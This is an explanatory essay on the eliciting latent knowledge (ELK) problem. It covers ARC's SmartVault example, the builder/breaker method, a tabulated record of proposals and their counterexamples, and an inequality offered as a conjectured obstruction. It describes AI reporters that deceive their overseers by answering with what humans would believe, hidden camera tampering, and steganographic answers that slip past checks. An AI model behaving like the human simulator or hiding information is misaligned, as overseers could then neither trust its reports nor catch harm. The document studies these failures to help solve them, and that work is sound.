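# From Recurring Counterexamples to a Conjectured Obstruction in AI Alignment

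## What an obstruction is, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI alignment is the field of research that aims to make AI systems act as the people who build them intend. Part of the work happens on paper, where one researcher proposes a way of training a system and another describes a counterexample, which is a situation in which a system trained that way would do something clearly bad. After some rounds of this, several proposals may have failed in similar ways. The failures may share a cause, in which case the next proposal of the same kind will fail too. Or the proposals may have come from a few people who think alike, and a newcomer would try something different. A researcher who suspects a common cause can make the general claim that every method of a certain kind fails, for a stated reason and under stated assumptions. That claim is a conjectured obstruction until somebody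 proves it.

One well-documented case is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it has worked out about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem and describes a series of attempted solutions, each with the counterexample that defeated it.

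### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its owner does not know how to operate its many sensors and moving parts, so an AI does. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People watch predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted outcome looks good.

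The judgments depend on what the camera shows, which can be misleading. Suppose one action sequence lets a thief steal the diamond but leaves the camera transmitting a picture of it on its pedestal. The footage looks perfect, so the search may well pick this sequence over one that protects the diamond. The owner cannot catch the problem by reading the actions, which are too complicated to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is in an unstable position.

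The predictor must still represent the tampering in some form to predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft. In that sense it "knows" about the theft. The proposed way to extract this knowledge is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject every plan that gets the answer "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

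### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious first attempt is to train the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy tampering. They answer the questions, and the reporter is trained to match their answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow what happens.

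To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume a simple kind of predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can compute the probabilities of the others' values. They assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

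Training could then produce a direct translator. This reporter looks through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match. Training could also produce a human simulator. This one takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the two would answer like this:

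| Stage | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training | A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes it | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| After training | A sophisticated plan replaces the camera's signal, and the diamond goes | The diamond | No | Yes |

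Let *v* be the footage, *a* the actions and *s* the predictor's internal state. Let *H(v, a)* be the answer a person would give, and *T(s)* the answer that the direct translator reads off the predictor. The human simulator outputs *H(v, a)* on every input. If people and the predictor both get every training question right, then *T(s)* = *H(v, a)* throughout the training set. Any loss (the error score that training minimizes) computed from the answers is then the same for both reporters, so the data don't favour either. If people get even one label wrong where the predictor has it right, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such errors aside, since the problem arises without them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the error-free case to a coin flip between the truth and what the questioner believes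 is true.

None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two reporters would result. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a training method for language models, still explains ELK using the same two reporters.

### The game of builder and breaker

The exchange above is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes algorithms and a breaker describes how they might fail, though one person can play both parts. A round goes as follows.

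1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it was to train on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world described only as far as it matters. Here the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
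5. The builder may attack the scenario, by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy, though often the builder can first revise the reporter described in step 3. Play usually starts from a loose idea that many strategies could share, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder fills in details only when that proves hard. Both sides leave much informal, on the understanding that they could make it precise if challenged.

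Step 5 can change the outcome, at least for a time. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) recalls a failure story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He then changed the story so that the AI used a model that was only lower-level than human concepts, or more alien, and the same difficulty came back. A contradiction in one version of a counterexample may therefore leave the underlying problem unsolved.

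*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, treats the two players as collaborators who guard against different errors, and asks the breaker for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. This request makes the game useful for finding obstructions. There have also been many proposals to consider. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's prize contest for ELK algorithms received 197 entries and paid out $274,000.

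### What the breaker has to show

ARC applies a worst-case standard, rejecting a method as soon as anyone finds a plausible test case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. A test case can assume that predictors are Bayes nets, even if nobody believes that real ones are, as long as the assumption is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this standard. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another, and thinking through a toy case on paper takes far less time than running an experiment.

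A counterexample under this standard is a failure that has not been ruled out, not a prediction that the failure will happen. The essay on builder and breaker uses the example of wireheading, in which a system trained by reward takes control of the reward signal. Researchers claim only that reward signals cannot rule this out, but readers of the alignment literature could easily conclude that researchers are sure it will happen.

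How much the standard demands depends on what counts as "plausible". A commenter on *My research methodology* observed that under a loose reading the breaker may use anything logically and physically possible, while under a strict reading the method is close to ordinary reasoning about typical cases. Christiano replied that this is a spectrum and he saw no need to draw a firm line.

A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* went further and objected to the game itself. The commenter argued that researchers who keep designing around speculative dangers end up in a small, contorted corner of the possible solutions, and give up on simple methods when they could have asked under what training conditions the danger is real. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make that argument in response to a counterexample. The rules do allow this, but it only helps if builders do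 it. If they don't, a run of similar failures may reflect which corner they were searching.

ARC also requires a method to be competitive, meaning that it uses only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it. Ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed for the AI itself. The worry is that otherwise somebody will build the more dangerous version because it takes less computation. So the breaker can also win by showing that a method needs too much computation, but an obstruction of this kind would not stop a developer who was willing to use the extra computation.

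Finally, a bad answer counts against a method only if the model gave it "despite knowing better", which Christiano and colleagues divide into three conditions.

- The model understands the question. It is sufficient that the model can predict what people would answer to almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away is a clear case of robbery. Somebody who replaces its atoms one by one over many years is not.
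- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

The stolen diamond meets all three, and the counterexample still works when much is hidden from people. In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explained that the thief's technology may be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. Another reply in the thread adds that there may be nothing a human could do to find this out, and that "yes" would still be a plainly false answer to whether the diamond is there.

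The third condition is the least precise, because Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgment. This matters little for the counterexamples they discuss, since hardly anyone would dispute that the predictor has the relevant information. But a proof that covered every method in a class would need a more precise criterion.

### When failure counts as progress

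In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that when he has no new algorithms but a stock of failure stories, he tries to "unify and generalize them" into a story about why alignment could turn out to be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition" for his work, alongside finding an algorithm that survives. He hopes such a story would expose the fundamental difficulty, for instance by showing which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. Christiano and colleagues set two similar goals for ELK. One is a solution that appears to work on paper. The other is a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and also "undermines our intuition that ELK ought to be possible". Undermining that intuition is a much stronger requirement than defeating the known algorithms, since a test case could defeat them all only because people haven't thought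 of the right algorithm yet.

Several claims of different strength are easy to confuse here. The weakest is that a single counterexample defeats the method it was aimed at. For example, a reporter trained on easy questions reports that a stolen diamond is safe.

A family of counterexamples is a set of such cases that share a mechanism. Human simulators are one family, because when the builder changes the training data, the breaker can change whose beliefs the reporter simulates. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* places them in a wider family with wireheading, because feedback that fits the behaviour people want will also fit an accurate model of the process that produces the feedback. A family includes only failures that somebody has already described.

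A conjectured obstruction also covers methods that nobody has tried. One example is the claim that no competitive training method can guarantee a direct translator in every plausible test case. Christiano and colleagues did not make this claim in 2021. They thought it unclear whether ELK contained any fundamental difficulty, and wrote that if it did, nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured it.

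A proof of impossibility applies only where its assumptions hold. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own causal model of the world makes most probable. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. They prove that such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, not that it will. The theorem does not cover a method that chooses between agents by what they compute internally, because such a method is not indifferent. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

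## Recording each failure: how the proposals for honest reporting broke

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the call for entries to its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) claimed that it could describe a failing case for every training strategy it had thought of so far. A tally of failures alone does little to reveal a common cause, so a researcher looking for one needs to record what each strategy rewards, which bad reporter scores at least as well as the honest one, and what the breaker had to assume about the world for the counterexample to work.

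The assumption is the easiest of these to leave out. It matters because the builder can attack it, and because two failures with the same bad reporter may need predictors so different that no single test case could contain both. The Alignment Research Center also used it to judge its contest. In the *ELK prize results*, a proposal broadly earned a prize if defeating it required a substantive new pessimistic assumption, and otherwise at most an honourable mention.

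The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* sorts proposals by the hope behind them, such as the hope that covert tampering will resemble tampering people can see. The contest results sort them by counterexample. The table below lists them roughly in the order builders might try them: better labels, then penalties on the reporter, then four families of contest entries.

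| Proposal | What it rewards | Bad reporter that does as well or better | Assumption the breaker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only easy questions | Matching labels people are sure of | Simulates a person watching the footage | The predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets |
| Let the vault's human operator label | Matching labels on tricks that fool a viewer | Makes the best inference it can in the human net | The AI knows relevant facts that the human net lacks |
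| Have AI help people do science | Matching labels from better-informed people | Makes the best inference it can in the best model people could reach on the budget | Science can need far more computation than training to learn the same facts |
| Imitative generalization | Matching labels from people who use the best-predicting model | As in the row above | The best model has no nodes for diamonds or robbers |
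| Penalize complexity | A short description | Human simulator | The predictor's net is so large that translating it takes a longer description |
| Penalize computation time | Quick answers | Human simulator | The inference that training questions demand is not too hard |
| Penalize use of downstream variables | Reading the predictor's early results | Answers once it is clear what people will believe | What people will believe is sometimes settled before what is true |
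| Penalize working with many predictors | Depending on this predictor's details | Human simulator that gives nonsense answers if the predictor looks unfamiliar | The predictor is huge but simple to describe |
| Penalize inconsistency across inputs | Answers that fit together | Human simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the checks | There is a cheap way to pass |
| Usefulness to an auxiliary AI | Answers another model can use | Hides information in details nobody can check | Such details can carry a lot of information cheaply |
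| Continuity | Similar answers for similar predictor states | Human simulator | A small change in the predictor's state can stand for a large change in the world |
| Causal interventions | Plausible answers after an edit to the predictor | Reads a coded message in the edit and plays along | No fixed part of the predictor holds the answer to a given question |
| Sequence of reporters | Small changes from one reporter to the next | Translates the old part of the predictor and simulates people for the new part | The predictor acquires a separate, second way of predicting |

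### Better labels

The labels on easy questions recorded only what a viewer thought, so an obvious fix is to get labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and makes a plan that uses number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets training questions wrong, so the direct translator does better.

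The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough viewer, one who would check all hundred. Exact inference in the human Bayes net would take too much computation, so this reporter makes the best inference it can. To predict that the footage will look normal, the predictor must have detected weakness number 9, and a reporter that is equally good at inference should detect it too. If the predictor missed the operator's trick, the direct translator also gets the question wrong. The direct translator therefore does no better than this reporter on any question the operator labels. The reporter fails after training, when a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that follows from physics nobody has learned. No amount of inference in the human net will reveal this, so the reporter says that all is well.

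If people lack the physics, perhaps AI could teach it to them. Proposals for making such help trustworthy include debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that these work as well as anyone could hope. Their counterexample is that people may need more resources to discover the predictor's knowledge through science than gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, needed to find it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, might take far less compute to train than a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The bad reporter now makes the best inference it can in the best model that people could understand and reach with the available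 resources.

This assumption is weaker than it looks in the table. Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is plausible on its face, and concede that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. But they don't see how the builder would show this, or how to catch out a breaker who answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some particular fact. The counterexample also depends on ARC's rule that a method must be competitive.

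Imitative generalization is meant to close the gap in efficiency by having people adopt whatever gradient descent finds. It searches for the change to people's own model of the world that lets them, with AI assistance, predict the footage best, and it penalizes changes they consider improbable. The builder hopes that the selected change adds, say, a theory of transistors and leaves the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

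In the worst case, the best-predicting model may have no such nodes, or it may keep them but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the footage very well without knowing how to label a question about the diamond. The standard example of this problem, called ontology mismatch, is an AI that models the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be so clean. They worry most about messy ones, in which the AI's working parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognize.

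They compare the position to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who run it. Working out the code from inside the universe might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code, the match between its variables and everyday objects might "click into place" within a few years. They want a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model the breaker proposes, but they don't have one. People therefore have a Bayes net that predicts well, but they could train the wrong reporter while searching for the right one.

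The wrong reporter has changed a great deal, though Christiano and colleagues still call it a human simulator for convenience. At first it simulated one person watching a video. By the time of the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) meant a model that simulates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. ARC admits that a simulator this strong might be too slow or too complex to win, or might even answer every question correctly, but says that showing this would take a new argument. A record that listed only "human simulator" in every row would hide these possibilities.

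### Penalties on the reporter

When better labels can't distinguish the reporters, the builder can look at how they compute their answers. Training then minimizes *A(r)* + *λR(r)*, where *A(r)* is the error of reporter *r* on the training questions, *R(r)* is a penalty on some property of the reporter, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. If *A* is equal for both reporters, training selects the one with the lower penalty.

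Penalizing complexity is a natural approach because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the size of the human model is fixed.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules based on their neighbours. The predictor tracks single cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that occupies five cells and moves diagonally. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, has to store the exact pattern of cells for every kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator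 stores only how the objects behave, so its length should grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the direct translator may be the longer program.

The breaker can use the same example against a penalty on computation time, since checking for a large pattern means checking every cell, but must also assume that the inference required by the training questions is not too hard. This is because the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own in the human net, and this saving might grow as the AI does. Inference can't be easy in general, because nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key. But the direct translator couldn't read the message either, so adding questions about encrypted messages to the training set wouldn't separate the two.

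Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than those before it. They can't rule out a cleverly built dataset on which translation saves enough time for a direct translator to score best, and they leave the search for one open. They would also be interested in a partial success, where translation is only a useful step and the best-scoring reporter has to contain a direct translator somewhere inside it. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any task that calls for a direct translator.

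In a related proposal, the builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation behind the variables it reads. This is meant to favor the direct translator, because the predictor computes the facts about the diamond before it computes the predicted footage, which the human simulator needs. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long after he has gone. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

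The penalty on computation favors reporters that stop early. An honest reporter would stop when it finds a good argument that the diamond is in the room. A bad reporter can stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is there. For example, a thief might rig the camera first and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still undecided, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is there, so the bad reporter immediately answers "yes". If this shortcut ever saves computation on a training question, training can produce a reporter that uses it. This reporter is no longer a pure human simulator, because it also looks for arguments about the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues find that encouraging because the penalty seems to have forced the bad reporter to do something like direct translation,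 though the shortcut still makes it unreliable.

The builder next penalizes the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The direct translator works with few because it relies on the predictor's internal details. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which gives gibberish if anybody rearranges the predictor. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with a great many predictors. The breaker responds with a human simulator that memorizes what the predictor should look like, makes a quick random check before each answer, and answers nonsensically if the check fails. This simulator works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty.

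Memorizing a predictor takes parameters, so the breaker must assume the predictor is simple to describe. But the counterexamples to the complexity and time penalties need a predictor with an enormous number of nodes. Both assumptions can hold if the predictor is something like a simulation of physics, with countless atoms obeying a few laws. But the predictor would also have to encode which arrangements of atoms are likely at the outset, including the ones that make up people, and that isn't simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this difficulty rescues the proposal, but they say the question isn't completely settled. The record needs its last column because conflicts like this one show up only when the assumptions are listed side by side.

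The last of the five penalties compares answers across many inputs. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault's AI stops him, which it does 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time, the AI tampers with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some action sequences have a feature X, perhaps repeated access to one location in memory, that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering given X at 49%. People see X but don't recognize its significance, so their estimate of tampering stays at 1%. Given X, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time, while people would expect 2%.

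The human simulator takes the predicted footage and explains it in human terms. When the diamond looks safe, people think tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely, so the simulator reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if they were independent. The builder can therefore identify the human simulator by the strong negative correlation between its reports of tampering and of a successful defence, and penalize it.

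To get around this, a reporter can start from the human simulator's answers, search for telltale correlations, and shift its answers to cancel them. It has to know which way people's estimates are wrong, and finding out seems to require running the full predictor many times, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, then a model of size 2*N* could catch many human errors using almost no compute by comparison. More generally, Christiano and colleagues expect some way of cheating to exist because otherwise the consistency checks alone would establish the truth. Still, they call the argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check may well give translation a large advantage. The entries for time and consistency therefore record a difficulty that ARC failed to overcome, and they should count for less than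 the other rows in any search for a pattern.

### Four families from the contest

Many contestants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. This was meant to favour honest answers, which carry useful information in a simple form, but the reporter can also pass information in other ways. The simplest is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one, here by varying the wording of an answer without changing its meaning. The Alignment Research Center considered such channels essentially always available and gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed because of them.

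Better versions restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. To break these versions, the breaker needs facts that nobody can check and that the other answers don't determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A builder can exclude irrelevant questions like that one. But wherever tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle many relevant facts, including whether anyone tampered, so the reporter may use its answer to that question as part of the code. It is not obvious that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. ARC had to assume that it sometimes could, and gave these proposals prizes.

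The continuity proposal starts from a series of robberies in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing the untouched room. The screen goes up twice as fast on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing sudden switches therefore looks promising, but it requires defining when two situations are close, which is difficult.

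The straightforward definition counts two situations as close if the predictor's internal states are close. But a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but describes a very different world. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a human simulator's may change less. Contestants could ask for a smoother representation, but even in the world itself, a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC looked for a definition under which the direct translator is smoother than the human simulator and didn't find one.

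Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to edit the predictor. A person picks a question about a scene and specifies a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone." The procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, recomputes everything downstream of the change, and asks the reporter further questions. People then judge whether the new answers make sense together. They know what the edit was supposed to do, so they aren't relying only on the footage.

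This works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the predictor. A predictor that lists facts in the order it encounters them has no such parts, and a bad reporter can then reserve one spot in the list as a signal. If the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If the spot has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of an imagined scene and simulates a person answering questions about that scene. Altering one spot is a much smaller edit than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the procedure chooses it, and every later answer is plausible.

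Several contestants proposed avoiding the leap to an alien predictor by training a series of gradually stronger predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, with a reporter for each, and penalizing only the difference between consecutive reporters. For a simple enough *M*₁, direct translation might be the simplest way to answer. After that, each small update to the translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulating people, which always takes at least a certain amount of new machinery. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

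The breaker assumes that the predictor later acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking cells and then add a model of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. At first, the new model has very little weight in the final prediction. The predictor's output changes smoothly, but an honest reporter needs a whole new translator at once, and simulating people for the new part may be easier. The result is a hybrid that is honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them. A builder could object that the predictor may learn its own translation between cells and gliders, which the reporter could borrow. ARC replies by also assuming that the predictor gains more by using the same capacity to improve the new model. Each such reply can be reasonable, but it makes the test case more specific, so the row should list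 every assumption the breaker has used.

### When two failures count as one

Another group of contestants penalized reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They hoped that a human simulator would need everything that goes into the footage, while a direct translator would need only the few activations that concern the diamond. This fails in a familiar way, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. The Alignment Research Center said this counterexample and its own about downstream variables were "not technically the same" but had "identical structure". It was therefore unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize, but it rarely had to decide, since most of them had other features that required a more complicated counterexample.

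One penalty grows with how late in the predictor's computation the reporter has to look, and the other with how much the reporter has to look at. Both penalize using information from the predictor, and reporting what people will believe sometimes incurs a smaller penalty than reporting what is true. A breaker could turn one counterexample into the other by changing what the penalty measures, which is a good reason to treat them as one mechanism. The counterexamples still rest on different assumptions. A predictor might determine people's beliefs early but spread the evidence for them over many activations, in which case only the penalty on downstream variables would fail.

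So it seems best to keep both rows and mark them as sharing a mechanism. Merging them would obscure which predictors each failure needs, while counting them as independent would overstate the evidence for a common cause, since the second took little more than a change of wording. Two rows from different sources arguably share a mechanism too, though the resemblance is looser. The reporter that checks whether the predictor looks familiar and the reporter that watches for a signal both behave differently when they detect that somebody has altered the predictor. The first responds with nonsense so that it seems to depend on a single predictor, while the second needs its simulated answers to be convincing.

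The human simulator in the table carries its own model of people. In practice it could borrow the predictor's model, since a good predictor of the vault also has to predict the people around it. Christiano and colleagues say that these two versions behave alike in most respects, and they discuss only the reporter with its own model. That version needs fewer assumptions, because it doesn't matter whether the predictor models people at all. A builder who stopped the borrowing would still face a reporter that models people by itself, if that is simpler than translating. Preventing this probably takes something other than a penalty on complexity.

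Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide the difficulties of ELK into two "genres of counterexamples." The first is ontology mismatch. The second is learned optimization, in which the predictor itself contains a process that learns or plans. They don't think anyone can draw a precise line between the two. They therefore distrust research that assumes one genre is solved in order to study the other, since a failure that doesn't fully belong to either could go unrecorded.

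## From shared structure to a stated conjecture

The rows of the record have more in common than they seem to. One way to find what they share is to remove details until a counterexample stops working. The diamond can go, because it makes no difference what the vault guards. So can the camera, since any sensor that people rely on would do. Even the Bayes nets are probably dispensable. Christiano and colleagues also considered other kinds of predictor, including one that reasons by deduction in propositional logic, and as far as they could tell the situation was the same. It also doesn't matter whom the reporter simulates, which is someone watching a video in the early rows and a long chain of people and AI assistants in later ones. All that matters is that some process produces the labels and the reporter can imitate it.

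Other parts have to stay. The predictor must represent something that the labelling process can't detect, because otherwise a reporter that imitated the labelling process would always be right. The bad reporter must do at least as well as the honest one on everything that training measures, or training could select against it. The two reporters must also disagree about something important after training.

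Of these, the bad reporter's equal or better score causes the failure. A gap in knowledge would be harmless if training picked the honest reporter anyway. But a conjecture that leaves out too much detail becomes too general. "A model can do well in training and badly afterwards" fits every row, but it also fits most of machine learning, so it gives no particular reason to expect the next ELK proposal to fail. A useful conjecture has to include a reason why the bad reporter scores so well, and the record suggests one for penalties on the reporter.

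### An inequality between penalties

Call the direct translator *T* and the human simulator *S*. If their errors on the training questions are equal, the penalty *R* decides between them, and training prefers the human simulator exactly when

*R(S)* < *R(T)*.

This holds for any positive weight *λ* on the penalty, so the builder can't change the outcome by adjusting it.

The simulator's cost depends on the size of its human model, *h*, and the translator's on the number of nodes in the predictor, *n*. Training a bigger predictor increases *n* and leaves *h* alone. If translation gets more expensive without limit as *n* grows, then beyond some size

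*R(S)*, which depends on *h*, < *R(T)*, which depends on *n*.

Suppose that simulating a person takes 10⁹ operations per question, and that translation takes 0.01 operations per predictor node because the translator has to do a little work on one node in every hundred. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity.

| Nodes in the predictor | Cost of simulation | Cost of translation | What a time penalty favours |
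|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | Honesty, by a factor of 10 |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | Simulation, by a factor of 100 |

A developer who tested the time penalty at 10¹⁰ nodes would correctly find that it worked, but the same penalty would select the wrong reporter at 10¹³ nodes.

The example assumes that simulation takes the same number of operations at every size, and a builder should attack that assumption. Suppose instead that simulation takes 10⁴ × √*n* operations, which is still 10⁹ at 10¹⁰ nodes. The break-even point then moves from 10¹¹ to 10¹² nodes. If simulation instead takes 0.1 operations per node, it again takes 10⁹ at 10¹⁰ nodes, but translation takes a tenth as many operations at every size, so there is no break-even point. You couldn't tell these three cases apart from a single measurement at 10¹⁰ nodes. To defeat the counterexample, the builder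 needs training questions that make the simulator's work grow at least as fast as the translator's.

The inequality also explains why Christiano and colleagues felt able to set mistaken labels aside. Mistakes give the human simulator a lower error *A*, but the honest reporter still wins as long as

*λ*[*R(S)* − *R(T)*] > *A(T)* − *A(S)*.

So a penalty that favours honesty leaves a margin for labelling errors. In their example, if 10,000 labelled cases are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. Past the break-even point there is no such margin, even with perfect labels.

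The inequality gives a reason for failure, but it covers only a handful of rows in the record. It fits the penalties on complexity and computation time well. It fits the penalty on downstream variables only in part, because there the bad reporter has to read the predictor until people's beliefs are settled, so its penalty depends on the predictor too. The penalty is still lower, but for a different reason, since beliefs are sometimes settled before the facts are. The rows about better labels involve no penalty, and in the rows about hidden messages the bad reporter wins by being more useful to the second AI. The broader condition, that the bad reporter does at least as well on everything training measures, covers the whole record but explains little.

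### Nine features of one world

The first attempt to describe the failures in general terms came with the contest. The Alignment Research Center listed nine features of a world in which ELK seemed particularly hard. It asked that a new proposal either work in a world with all nine or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together.

1. The predictor's net and the human net can be so different that a correct translation between them takes a very long description.
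2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large amount.
3. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each node of the human net depends on a constant fraction of it. Translation therefore takes arbitrarily much computation.
4. Inference in the human net is easy enough for the human simulator to answer as well as the direct translator does, at far lower cost. People asking questions can't think of any that would require hard inference.
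5. A model that is working out an answer can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
6. The predictor's net is very large but has a short description, shorter than that of the human net.
7. Some sequences of actions lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and that looks innocent in the human net.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal it. Somebody may have cut the camera and the controls off from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation.
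9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common, as far as people can see, with the detectable kind. Its early steps are of no use for detectable tampering either.

Most of these features are familiar from the individual counterexamples. The constant fraction in the third makes translation require a fixed amount of work per node in the numerical example. The fourth makes an exception because the Alignment Research Center couldn't rule out that whoever designs the algorithm would find a trick for generating hard questions. The last three are about tampering and rule out some practical solutions, such as having the owner check afterwards by moving something in the vault and watching what happens.

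Putting all nine entries in one world constrains the breaker more than it may seem to. A breaker who answers proposals one at a time can pick a new world for each, but here one world has to fit the whole list. If two entries conflict, no such world exists.

The most interesting possible conflict is between the first feature and the sixth. Suppose the predictor reasons about quarks. A person doesn't know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but does know that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle. A reporter could store only those facts and, before answering anything, search for the arrangement of quarks that fits them. This would take a much shorter description than a complete dictionary, since a few facts are enough to single out diamonds. If this worked, a predictor with a short description would also have a translator with a short description, contrary to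 the first feature.

Christiano and colleagues take this approach seriously, especially where the predictor is very simple. They worry mainly that the search might return a human simulator, which also fits everything people know about diamonds. The builder would need a compact way to exclude the simulator, and they don't know whether one exists. So nobody had shown whether the nine features conflict.

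### "You get what you train for"

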